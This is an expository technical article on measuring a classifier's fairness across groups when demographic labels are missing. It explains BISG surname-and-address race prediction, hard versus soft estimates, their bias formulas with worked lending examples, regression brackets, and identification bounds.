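# Auditing a classifier's fairness without demographic labels, using a second classifier that predicts group membership

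## What an audit without group labels measures, and how

A fairness audit compares a model's decisions across groups of people. The model might approve loans, shortlist job applicants or select patients for extra care, and the groups might be races, sexes or age bands. If the records include each person's group, auditors can simply compare the groups' rates of favourable decisions. Often they don't, and auditors then commonly use a second classifier to predict each person's group from other information, such as a surname and an address, and compute the comparison from its predictions. Regulators, health researchers and technology companies have all used this method. The second classifier is never right about everyone, and its errors affect the measured gap between groups. The central question about the method is whether a more accurate classifier gives a more accurate measure of the gap,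 as one would expect.

A model still needs an audit even if race and sex are kept out of its inputs. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2024) point out in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* that people of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, so a model that uses ZIP codes can end up sorting applicants by race.

### Three gaps between groups

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, describe each person in such an audit by four quantities. The decision, Ŷ, is the output of the deployed classifier being audited. It is 1 if favourable, such as an approved loan, and 0 if not. The true outcome, Y, is the fact that would justify the decision. In lending, Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, with A = a for a group generally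 at an advantage and A = b for one at a disadvantage. The proxy variables, Z, are other facts about the person from which one can predict A.

Three measures of disparity recur in this literature:

Demographic disparity = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

True positive rate disparity = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1)

False positive rate disparity = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 0)

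The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that gets a favourable decision; any further conditions after the bar restrict it to part of the group. If a lender's model approves 70% of group a and 50% of group b, the demographic disparity is 0.20. This gap can arise because equally creditworthy applicants are treated differently across groups, or because the groups differ in the share of members who would repay. The true positive rate disparity excludes the second source by comparing approval rates only among people who would repay, and the false positive rate disparity does the same among people who would default. Kenfack and colleagues say that a model with no true positive rate disparity satisfies "equal opportunity", and that one with no disparity in either rate satisfies "equalized odds". Some auditors divide the two groups' approval rates instead of subtracting them. The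 four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, sets 0.8 as the lowest acceptable ratio.

The second and third measures need Y, which is a problem in lending because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The lender's own records therefore lack Y for people the calculation has to include. Demographic disparity needs only decisions and group membership. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, call it simple and widely used but acknowledge its flaws.

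### Why the group is missing

US lenders are the standard example. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule and its exceptions as *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. Mortgage lenders and many lenders to small businesses must collect the information, and any creditor may request it to test its own compliance, provided that applicants can decline to answer. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders normally have no record of an applicant's race. The Act also forbids racial discrimination in this lending, so regulators and compliance officers have to look for it without data on race.

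Elsewhere, demographic labels are usually missing for practical reasons. Kallus and colleagues note that health plans lack race and ethnicity data for most of their members, partly because collecting it costs money and partly because patients fear how others might use their answers. Many image datasets never had demographic labels.

### Predicting the group

An attribute classifier is a model that predicts the protected attribute from proxy variables. It usually outputs a probability for each group, such as 0.72 for White and 0.17 for Black, and the user decides how to use them. The auditor does not have to train it on the lender's customers, and the best-known example is built entirely from published census tables.

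That case is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Elliott, Morrison and colleagues developed it for health plans that needed data on their members' race but didn't have it, and validated it on 1,921,133 enrollees of one national plan (*Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, 2009). Researchers have since applied it to policing, eviction and voter turnout, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*. The CFPB also adopted it for fair-lending work.

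The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the procedure. It starts from two public tables. One is the Census Bureau's list of surnames held by at least 100 people, with the percentage of each name's bearers in six racial and ethnic categories; the version from the 2000 census has 151,671 names and covers about 90% of the population. The other table counts the adults of each category in every small area of the country. The surname gives a first probability, and the address then moves it up or down by Bayes' rule:

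P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)], with the sum running over all groups r′

Here r is a group, s a surname and g a place. P(r | s) is the share of people named s who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r's members nationwide who live in g. It is easy to confuse with P(r | g), the share of g's residents who belong to r.

The CFPB works through the example of someone named Smith who lives in California. A real audit would use a much smaller area, normally a census block group, or the ZIP code when the address is imprecise.

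| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.37% |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.00% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.61% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.65% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.83% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.54% |

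The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The probability for Black is 1.34 ÷ 8.06, or about 16.6%, down from 22.22% based on the surname alone. A group gains probability if more than 8.06% of its members live in California and loses it if fewer do. The share for White is close to 8.06%, so its probability hardly changes, while the share for Hispanic is more than three times that, so its probability more than triples.

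Bayes' rule requires P(g | r, s), the share of people of group r *and surname s* who live in g. The Census Bureau does not publish race, surname and place in one joint table, so BISG substitutes P(g | r). The substitution is exact only if surname and location are independent given race. In an example from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), this independence means that once we know a person is White, learning that their surname is Smith tells us nothing more about where they live.

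In real settlement patterns, surname and address can be related even among people in the same racial category. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. Both sets of names fall into the single census category of Asian or Pacific Islander, so within that category a surname carries information about the address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, observe that families cause the same problem on a smaller scale, since relatives who share a surname often live near one another.

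Several extensions keep the same design. One adds the first name by multiplying each product in the formula by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f. This also assumes that first names are independent of surname and place given race. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) provides a table for this purpose, with 4,250 first names drawn from mortgage applications. Another extension handles surnames missing from the census list. The CFPB's procedure drops people with these surnames, roughly a tenth of the records. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) instead estimates a starting probability for such names with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a statistical model can use.

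Other attribute classifiers use different proxy variables. The CFPB predicts sex from first names, using Social Security Administration data. Auditors of facial recognition systems can use a classifier that predicts demographic attributes from the face images. Some classifiers use text, such as a person's social media posts.

### From group probabilities to a disparity

Suppose that the auditor now has a decision and a set of group probabilities for everyone. Two ways of combining them are common.

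Hard assignment gives each person one group label. Chen and colleagues define a version in which the auditor picks a threshold q of at least one half, assigns a person to group a if the probability of a exceeds q or to group b if the probability of b exceeds q, and drops everyone else. The estimated demographic disparity is the approval rate among people labelled a minus the approval rate among people labelled b. Auditors differ in how they treat people below the threshold. The CFPB describes a rule under which, at a threshold of 80%, a person with an 82% probability of being Black counts as Black and a person with a 53% probability counts as non-Black. With only two groups, the rule of Chen and colleagues would drop the second person at the same threshold.

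Soft re-weighting counts each person in every group, in proportion to the group probabilities. Write pᵢ(u) for the probability that person i belongs to group u. The estimated approval rate of group u is

m(u) = Σ pᵢ(u) × Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ(u)

with both sums running over everyone in the audit, and the estimated demographic disparity is m(a) − m(b). Two people who each have a probability of 0.5 of being Black add up to one Black person in the denominator. This is close to how BISG's developers meant people to use it: *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, a study of claimants in Washington State, adds up probabilities over records and cautions that the method is not designed to label individual ones.

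For the true positive rate disparity, both methods apply the same formulas to a smaller set of people, those with Y = 1. The soft estimate for group u becomes

t(u) = Σ pᵢ(u) × Ŷᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ Σ pᵢ(u) × Yᵢ

and the disparity is t(a) − t(b). Replacing Yᵢ by 1 − Yᵢ gives the false positive rate version.

Eight invented loan applicants show the difference.

| Person | Probability of a | Probability of b | Approved (Ŷ) | Would repay (Y) |
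|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Hard assignment with a threshold of 0.8 puts persons 1, 2 and 3 in group a, where two of the three were approved, and persons 6, 7 and 8 in group b, where one of the three was approved. It excludes persons 4 and 5. The estimated demographic disparity is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Soft re-weighting keeps all eight people. Their probabilities of belonging to group a add up to 4.00, and those of the approved people add up to 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 2.60, so the estimated approval rate for group a is 2.60/4.00 = 0.65. For group b the sums are 4.00 and 1.40, which gives a rate of 0.35 and an estimated disparity of 0.30.

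The true positive rate counts only the people who would repay, who are persons 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. With the threshold at 0.8, group a consists of persons 1 and 2, both approved, and group b consists of persons 6 and 7, one of them approved. The disparity is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The soft rates are 2.00 ÷ 2.50 = 0.80 for a and 1.00 ÷ 2.50 = 0.40 for b, so the soft disparity is 0.40.

| Estimate | Hard, threshold 0.5 | Hard, threshold 0.8 | Soft |
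|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate disparity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate disparity | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Every column uses the same decisions and probabilities, and the true demographic disparity may match none of the columns' values. It is 0.50 if the members of group a are persons 1 to 4, but zero if they are persons 1, 2, 3 and 5.

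### Calibration and statistical bias

Soft re-weighting relies on the group probabilities being calibrated, which means that they match real frequencies: of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group, 70% do belong to it. Checking this requires people whose group is on record. The CFPB sorted 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race and ethnicity by the applicant's BISG probability of being Hispanic. The 597 applicants with probabilities between 50% and 60% had an average probability of 55%, which predicts 328 Hispanic applicants, but only 279 (47%) were recorded as Hispanic. Among applicants with probabilities above 90%, the average probability was about 97% and the real share was 90%.

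The CFPB suggests that the overcount occurs because BISG's tables describe the whole US population, in which 14% of adults were Hispanic in 2010, while only 7% of mortgage applicants were Hispanic. Probabilities that are calibrated for one population can be miscalibrated for another. They can even be calibrated for all applicants but miscalibrated for those who would repay, on whom the true positive rate depends.

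Calibration is different from accuracy. A classifier that gave every American adult in 2010 a 14% chance of being Hispanic would have been calibrated for that population, but it would not have distinguished Hispanic adults from others.

"Bias" has two meanings in this field. In everyday discussion, a biased model is an unfair one. Statistical bias is systematic error, the difference between an estimate's average over many samples and the true value. A larger sample reduces random error but not statistical bias. Kallus and colleagues use "bias" only in the statistical sense and call differences in treatment "disparities". The distinction is useful because an auditor's estimate of the gap between two groups can have no statistical bias even when the model treats them very unequally, and can be badly wrong when the model treats them equally.

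### Who has which labels

How much an auditor can do about statistical bias depends on the labels available. In the hardest case, the protected attribute and the decision are recorded in separate datasets that nobody can link. Kallus and colleagues describe a lender's file with decisions, proxy variables and perhaps outcomes, and a second source, such as the census, with proxy variables and race. In their example, the lender's file shows that an applicant named Jones in ZIP code 94122 was approved for a loan and later defaulted. According to the other source, a Jones in that ZIP code has a 47% chance of being White. Neither source shows whether White Joneses in 94122 get loans more often than other Joneses there.

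Sometimes the true attribute is known for a small part of the audit data, called a labelled subsample. Chen and colleagues report that health plans can ask new members for their race but cannot obtain it for existing ones. Similarly, a company that makes the question optional will get answers from some of its customers. The auditor can use this subsample to test the attribute classifier on the population under audit and measure how its errors relate to the decisions. The people with labels may still differ from the rest, particularly if they chose to answer.

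An audit needs no attribute classifier when everyone has a group label. US mortgage applications come close to this, and Florida and North Carolina publish voter files with self-identified race. Researchers use such records to test the method by hiding the labels, estimating the disparity from names and addresses, and comparing the result with the disparity calculated from the labels.

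## How hard labels and soft weights distort the measured gap

Chen and colleagues derived formulas for the statistical bias of soft re-weighting and hard assignment, assuming that the group probabilities are correct. The bias depends on how differently the audited model treats people from different groups who have the same proxy variables, and people from the same group who have different proxy variables. The attribute classifier's error rate scales these differences up or down.

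### A town with two neighbourhoods

Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, North and South, with 100 loan applicants in each. North has 70 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, and South has 30 from a and 70 from b. The auditor knows these shares and every applicant's address, but not their group. Each applicant in North therefore has a 0.7 probability of belonging to a, and each applicant in South has a 0.3 probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Hard assignment with a threshold of 0.5 labels everyone in North as a and everyone in South as b.

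The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, under four lending policies. The first two are examples from Chen and colleagues.

| Policy | Approved in North (a / b) | Approved in South (a / b) | True gap | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours b | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours a | 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
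| Group only | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Under the policy that favours a, the lender approves 56 of the 70 applicants from group a in North and 9 of the 30 in South, or 65 out of 100. For group b it approves 21 in North and 14 in South, or 35 out of 100, so the true gap is 30 points. The auditor sees only the totals of 77 approvals in North and 23 in South. Hard assignment labels everyone in North as a and everyone in South as b, so the measured gap is 77 − 23 = 54 points. Soft re-weighting gives group a an approval rate of 0.7 × 77% + 0.3 × 23% = 60.8% and group b a rate of 39.2%, a gap of 21.6 points.

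Although the attribute classifier is the same for all four policies and classifies 70% of people correctly under each, the gap estimated from hard labels ranges from 12 points too low to 60 points too high. The gap estimated from soft weights is exact for one policy, too high for another and too low for the other two.

### Soft re-weighting misses differences between neighbours

Soft re-weighting counts every applicant in North as 70% a and 30% b, whatever the applicant's real group. It therefore assigns both groups North's overall approval rate, and the estimate misses any difference in how the lender treats a and b applicants from the same area. It captures only the part of the gap that comes from where the groups live, which is 21.6 points under the policy that favours a. The missing 8.4 points come from the lender's preference for a among applicants from the same area.

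The general formula follows from the same reasoning. As the audit grows, the soft estimate of group u's approval rate approaches

E[P(A = u | Z) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

where E stands for the average over everyone in the audit. The true approval rate is

E[P(A = u and Ŷ = 1 | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

The soft estimate multiplies the probability of membership by the probability of approval, which is correct only if the two are independent among people with the same proxy variables. The joint probability minus this product is, by definition, the covariance of membership and approval given Z. Hence

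error of the soft rate for group u = −E[Cov(A = u, Ŷ | Z)] ÷ P(A = u)

With two groups, if a share p of the people in a neighbourhood belong to a, the covariance there is p(1 − p) times the difference between a's and b's approval rates. For the policy that favours a, this is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Half of all applicants belong to a, so the error in a's estimated rate is −0.021 ÷ 0.5, or −4.2 points, which makes the estimate 60.8% instead of 65%. The estimated rate for b is 4.2 points too high, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too small.

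The soft estimate has no error if approval does not depend on group among people with the same proxy variables. The "neighbourhood only" policy meets this condition, so the soft estimate is exact even though the classifier is wrong about 30% of people. The error can also be zero by chance, when a preference for group a in some places offsets a preference for group b in others.

Chen and colleagues point out that the condition holds automatically if the proxy variables include all of the audited model's inputs, because people with the same proxy variables then get the same decision and the covariance is zero. An auditor who could predict race from a credit model's own inputs would therefore get an unbiased estimate of demographic disparity, even if those inputs predicted race poorly. The right probabilities are hard to find in practice. BISG uses surname and address, while a credit model might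 use income, debts and repayment history, which the census tables behind BISG do not link to race. The auditor would need another dataset that records the credit model's inputs together with race for similar people.

When the condition fails, the direction of the error depends on which group does better among people with the same proxy variables. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proves that the soft estimate understates the gap if Black applicants are less likely than White applicants to get a loan at every combination of surname and location. It concludes that accurate and calibrated predictions are not enough for an unbiased estimate unless they are perfect. Under the policy that favours b, group b does better than its neighbours but worse overall, because most of its members live in South. The soft estimate misses this local advantage and so overstates the gap.

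### Why hard labels can exaggerate a gap

Under the "group only" policy, where address has no bearing on approval once group is known, wrong labels mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. In each labelled group, 30% of people belong to the other group, so the estimate is the true gap of 20 points times 1 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 8 points. This rule does not hold under the other policies, because approval and labelling errors both depend on where people live.

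To see how, call h the approval rate among members of group u whom the auditor correctly labels u. Call w the rate among people whom the auditor wrongly labels u, and s the rate among members of u whom the auditor labels as something else or drops. Let F be the share of people labelled u who belong elsewhere, and M the share of u's members who do not get the label. Then

hard estimate of u's rate = h + F(w − h)

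true rate of u = h + M(s − h)

error = F(w − h) − M(s − h)

In their theorem, Chen and colleagues write this error as three terms, which add up to the two given here. The difference w − h compares people from different groups who all have a high probability of belonging to u. The difference s − h compares members of the same group who have a low probability of belonging to u with those who have a high one.

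Under the policy that favours a, the figures for group a are h = 80%, w = 70% and s = 30%, with F and M both 0.3. The lender favours a over b within each neighbourhood, which lowers the estimate for a by 3 points because the auditor counts some less successful applicants from b as members of a. The difference between neighbourhoods raises the estimate by 15 points because the members of a whom the auditor misses live in South and get loans less often. The auditor therefore estimates group a's rate at 77%, when the true rate is 65%. The estimate for group b is 12 points too low, so the measured gap is 24 points too large.

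If the policy favours b, both differences raise the estimated gap, making it 36 points too large. The neighbourhoods account for 30 of those points and the preference among neighbours for the other 6.

Chen and colleagues expect overestimates to be common in lending because segregated neighbourhoods also tend to differ in income, and they found overestimates for Black and Hispanic applicants in US mortgage records. *ℓBISG* (2026) gives a formula for the error when labels come from lists of typical surnames. The error similarly depends on how outcomes within each group differ between people with surnames on one list and those with surnames on the other.

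To vary the two differences separately, Chen and colleagues simulated a town of 12,000 people in three neighbourhoods, where group a made up 20%, 50% and 80% of residents. The chance of approval depended on income. With a threshold of 0.75, the auditor dropped everyone in the mixed neighbourhood. In one set of simulations, both groups had the same income distribution within each neighbourhood. As the researchers increased the effect of income on approval, the hard estimate overstated the gap by more, while the soft estimate stayed correct. In another set, they changed the income difference between groups within neighbourhoods. The soft estimate overstated the gap when members of b earned more than their neighbours from a, and understated it when they earned less. The hard estimate overstated the gap by less as a's income advantage over b within neighbourhoods grew.

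### Why the threshold matters

A higher threshold makes the labels more reliable, which lowers F, but it also leaves more people without a label, which raises M. The estimate then depends less on differences between neighbours and more on how much a group's labelled members differ from its other members.

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives applications from 100 people in each of four neighbourhoods. Group a makes up 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the applicants, and the lender approves 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of them, regardless of group. The true gap is 26 points, and soft re-weighting recovers it exactly. Hard assignment with a threshold of 0.5 labels everyone, gets 75% of the labels right and estimates a gap of 40 points. Raising the threshold to 0.8 makes 90% of the labels right but increases the estimate to 60 points, because the auditor is comparing only the richest neighbourhood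 with the poorest, and 55% of each group's members do not count towards their own group's rate.

Lowering the threshold does not reliably make the measured gap more accurate. Chen and colleagues warn that the error can be smaller at a low threshold because two opposing errors happen to offset each other. They partly do so under the policy that favours a, but may not in other data. Lowering the threshold can also have no effect. In the town with two neighbourhoods, every threshold from 0.5 up to just below 0.7 gives the same labels, and any higher threshold labels nobody.

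### The regression estimate and a bracket for the true gap

Another way to use the group probabilities is to fit a straight line that predicts the decision from the probability of belonging to group a. The slope of that line is the regression estimate, which extrapolates from people with intermediate probabilities to people certain to belong to group a or group b.

In the town, the probability of belonging to a is 0.7 in North and 0.3 in South. Under the policy that favours a, the approval rates are 77% and 23%, so the slope of the line is 54 ÷ 0.4 = 135 points. No real gap can exceed 100 points. The slope is this steep because the line predicts an approval rate of 117.5% for people certain to belong to a and −17.5% for people certain to belong to b.

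Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, proved how the regression estimate and the soft estimate relate to the truth. Write p for the probability of belonging to a, and let A be 1 for members of a and 0 for members of b. In a large audit,

soft estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | p)] ÷ Var(A)

regression estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, p | A)] ÷ Var(p)

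The covariance in the soft formula is again the difference between neighbours, and it is positive if a's members do better than members of b with the same group probability. The covariance in the regression formula is positive if, within each group, people with a higher probability of belonging to a do better. If both are positive, the soft estimate is too low and the regression estimate too high. If both are negative, these errors are reversed. In either case, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The theorem extends a result from Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* used that result to compare US tax audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers.

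| Policy | True gap | Soft | Regression | Truth between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 40 | 40 | 250 | Yes, at the lower end |
| Favours b | 10 | 18.4 | 115 | No, both too high |
| Favours a | 30 | 21.6 | 135 | Yes |
| Group only | 20 | 3.2 | 20 | Yes, at the upper end |

When the lender favours b, the covariance between neighbours is negative, but the covariance within groups is still positive because both groups do better in North. An auditor who knew both signs would learn that the true gap is below 18.4 points, but would have no lower bound. An auditor who assumed the signs matched would report a range from 18.4 to 115 points for a true gap of 10 points.

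The regression estimate is exact under the "group only" policy, because the group probability is then unrelated to the decision within each group. It is no longer exact if the decision-maker responds to the proxy variables themselves. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* gives the example of a manager who reads job applications on paper and cannot see race, but may react to racial cues in a name or address. Two Black applicants could then get different decisions because one has a more typically Black surname. Such a reaction biases the regression estimate but not the soft estimate, because people with the same name and address set off the same reaction whatever their race.

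The soft estimate always equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(p) ÷ [p̄(1 − p̄)], where p̄ is the average probability. The multiplier is 0 for a classifier that gives everyone the same probability and 1 for a perfect classifier. In the town it is 0.16, so the regression estimate is more than six times the soft one, too large to be a useful upper bound. If the neighbourhoods were split 95 to 5, the multiplier would be 0.81. The policy that favours a would then give a soft estimate of 53.1 and a regression estimate of 65.6, with a true gap of 55. A better classifier narrows the range between the two estimates, but the true gap lies inside that range only if the signs match.

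Elzayn and colleagues check the signs on a labelled subsample. They sort the people in it into bins by group probability and measure how group relates to the decision within each bin, then measure how group probability relates to the decision within each group. The two estimates use the whole dataset. In their main tests on voter records, only 1,500 of 150,000 people had race labels. The method also works for disparity in true positive rates if every calculation covers only people with positive true outcomes and the group probabilities are correct for those people.

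### What wrong probabilities add

All these formulas assume correct group probabilities. Suppose an outdated census leads the auditor to give everyone in North an 80% chance of belonging to a, and everyone in South a 20% chance, while the real shares are still 70% and 30%. Under the "neighbourhood only" policy, the soft estimate rises from the correct 40 points to 60. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, it would fall to 20. The hard estimate stays at 100 in both cases because the labels do not change.

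Miscalibration can also put the true gap outside the range between the soft and regression estimates. Under the policy that favours a, the exaggerated probabilities of 80% and 20% give a soft estimate of 32.4 points and a regression estimate of 90. Both estimates are above the true gap of 30, even though the two covariances are positive when the auditor uses the correct probabilities.

Some miscalibration does little harm. If the auditor overstates group a's share by 10 points in both neighbourhoods, using 80% in North and 40% in South, the soft estimate under the "neighbourhood only" policy is 41.7 points, close to the true 40. Group a's total is 20% too high, but the difference in probability between the neighbourhoods is still correct. An auditor who checks only whether the predicted group totals match the true totals could worry about this harmless error and miss the exaggerated probabilities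 of 80% and 20%, which give exactly the right totals.

Elzayn and colleagues suggest using a labelled subsample to correct the probabilities, by regressing true membership on the group probability and taking the fitted values as the new probabilities. In the town, this turns 80% and 20% back into 70% and 30%. They also report that their bracket still held in tests with slightly miscalibrated probabilities.

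### More than two groups

The soft formula applies to one group at a time, so it holds for any number of groups. The hard formula does too, if w covers everyone whom the auditor wrongly labels u, who may come from any of the other groups. Xin and colleagues show that when an auditor puts hard race labels into a regression, each estimated group difference becomes a weighted mixture of the true differences for all groups. The weights come from the confusion matrix, the table of how often members of each group receive each label. In their price data, the labelling errors also varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of ZIP codes, and were correlated with the part of the price that the control variables left unexplained.

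Kurbucz (2026) shows in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* that an auditor can recover the exact differences between several groups under three main assumptions. The auditor regresses the outcome on each person's full set of group probabilities and on control variables, such as age or place of residence. The probabilities must be calibrated among people with the same controls, the differences between groups must not vary with the controls, and the probabilities must be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same group and controls. Of the town's policies, only "group only" meets the last assumption.

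Kurbucz then replaces the probabilities with something coarser, such as a label for the most likely group. The estimates become a matrix times the true differences, and the auditor can calculate that matrix from the probabilities and controls without knowing anyone's true group. With two groups and no controls, the matrix is a single number. For the town it is 0.4, so the hard estimate for the "group only" policy is 8 points when the true difference is 20. With more groups, hard labels can shrink some differences much more than others and mix them together.

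Hard labels also make the reported uncertainty misleading. In simulations with four groups and 8,000 people, Kurbucz calculated 95% confidence intervals for the combination of group differences that the probabilities carried the least information about. Intervals based on the probabilities contained the true value 95% of the time, while those based on each person's most likely group were 39% narrower and contained it 1% of the time. The regression treats hard labels as certain, so it reports too little uncertainty around an estimate that is already biased. More data makes this worse because it narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

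An auditor running a regression is sometimes better off with hard labels than with probabilities, as Kurbucz's audit of the UCI Adult dataset shows. The dataset has 30,162 usable records of people's income, race, job and education. Kurbucz hid race, predicted it from variables such as occupation, type of employer, family relationship and capital income, and estimated racial differences in the chance of a high income, with age, education and sex as controls. The hard labels matched recorded race for 88.5% of people. On the half of the data held out for comparison, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.023 with hard labels and 0.397 with probabilities. For two combinations of the racial differences, the probabilities gave −0.584 and −0.472, while recorded race gave −0.079 and −0.065.

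The proxy variables predict income directly, because a person's occupation affects earnings whatever the person's race. The regression therefore attributed differences between occupations to race. Hard labels discard most of the variation in probability among people with the same label, which probably removed much of this effect. The town's "neighbourhood only" policy shows the same pattern, with a true gap of 40 points, a hard-label estimate of 100 and a regression estimate of 250. Calibration was not the problem, since Kurbucz found almost no miscalibration and recalibrating the Adult probabilities raised the error to 0.463.

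Kurbucz got the opposite result from the turnout records of 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The only proxy variable was surname, which had almost no link to turnout once race and precinct were known. Assigning each voter the most likely race for their surname was correct for 63% of voters. The table shows how much each group's turnout differed from that of White voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations.

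| Group | Self-reported race | Probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Probabilities estimated the two large differences more accurately, and hard labels estimated the small one more accurately. Overall, the typical error was 0.042 with probabilities and 0.082 with hard labels. Regression on probabilities had smaller errors than hard labels with the much less accurate attribute classifier, but much larger errors with the more accurate one. The link between the proxy variables and the outcome explains this better than the classifiers' accuracy does.

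### Using the formulas in an audit

An auditor without group labels cannot calculate the covariances in these formulas, because they involve each person's true group. Outside knowledge may still show whether a covariance is positive or negative. Suppose a lender decides mainly on income, and members of group a earn more than their neighbours from group b almost everywhere. The soft estimate is then too low, and the auditor can report it as a minimum. Chen and colleagues consider this the main advantage of soft re-weighting, whose error has a single source, whereas the error of hard assignment depends on several quantities that can have opposing effects. But the argument requires knowledge of the particular lender, because a programme that gives group b easier terms could reverse the sign.

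A labelled subsample provides firmer evidence if it represents everyone else. In the 2024 version of their paper, Elzayn and colleagues assume that the labelled people, the unlabelled people and the data behind the group probabilities all come from the same population. The subsample must also be large enough to determine the sign of a small covariance, such as the 0.021 in the town. The theorem applies to very large samples, so Elzayn and colleagues widen their bracket to allow for random error in both estimates.

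Without labels or outside knowledge, the auditor knows only that the lender approved 77 people in North and 23 in South. Those totals could come from a lender that favours group a, with a true gap of 30 points, or from one that approves 77% of everyone in North and 23% of everyone in South, with a true gap of 21.6 points. The auditor cannot distinguish these lenders using only addresses and decisions, but can still calculate the identified range, which is the set of all gaps consistent with the totals.

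## What two separate datasets can and cannot establish

The town's auditor has one source that links addresses to decisions and another that links addresses to groups. Kallus and colleagues proved that two such datasets generally leave the disparity "unidentifiable", meaning that several values fit the data equally well. Collecting more records of the same two kinds does not help, because the auditor would learn the approval rate and group shares at each address more precisely, but still not which groups the approved people belonged to.

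### One free number in each neighbourhood

In North, 70 of the 100 applicants belong to group a. The lender approves 77 of the 100 under the policy that favours a, and x of those 77 belong to a.

| North | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 77 − x | 77 |
| Refused | 70 − x | x − 47 | 23 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The auditor knows the totals but none of the four inner cells. The totals give only three independent equations for four unknowns, so they don't determine x. The only other constraint is that no cell can be negative, which puts x between 47 and 70. In South, which has 30 applicants from a and 23 approvals in total, the same reasoning puts the number of approvals for a between 0 and 23.

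Across the town, the lender therefore approved between 47 and 93 of the 100 applicants from group a. It approved 100 people in total, so between 7 and 53 of the approvals went to group b. This puts the gap, a's approval rate minus b's, between −6 and +86 points. The true gap is 30 points, but the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher approval rate.

The limits on x are an instance of the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which bound how much two categories can overlap when only their sizes are known:

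max{0, P(A = a | Z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) − 1} ≤ P(A = a, Ŷ = 1 | Z) ≤ min{P(A = a | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)}

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller category. It also cannot be smaller than the amount by which the two categories together exceed 100%. In North, that minimum is 70% + 77% − 100% = 47%.

Averaging the lower limit over everyone in the audit and dividing by P(A = a) gives L(a), the lowest possible approval rate for group a. The upper limit gives U(a) in the same way. With two groups, the identified range for demographic disparity is

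from L(a) − U(b) to U(a) − L(b)

Kallus and colleagues proved that every value in this interval is possible and that no value outside it is, so narrowing the interval requires further information.

### How accuracy affects the width

Write p for a person's probability of belonging to a, and q for the approval rate among people with the same proxy variables. Subtracting the ends of the range and simplifying gives

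width = E[min{p, 1 − p, q, 1 − q}] × [1 ÷ P(A = a) + 1 ÷ P(A = b)]

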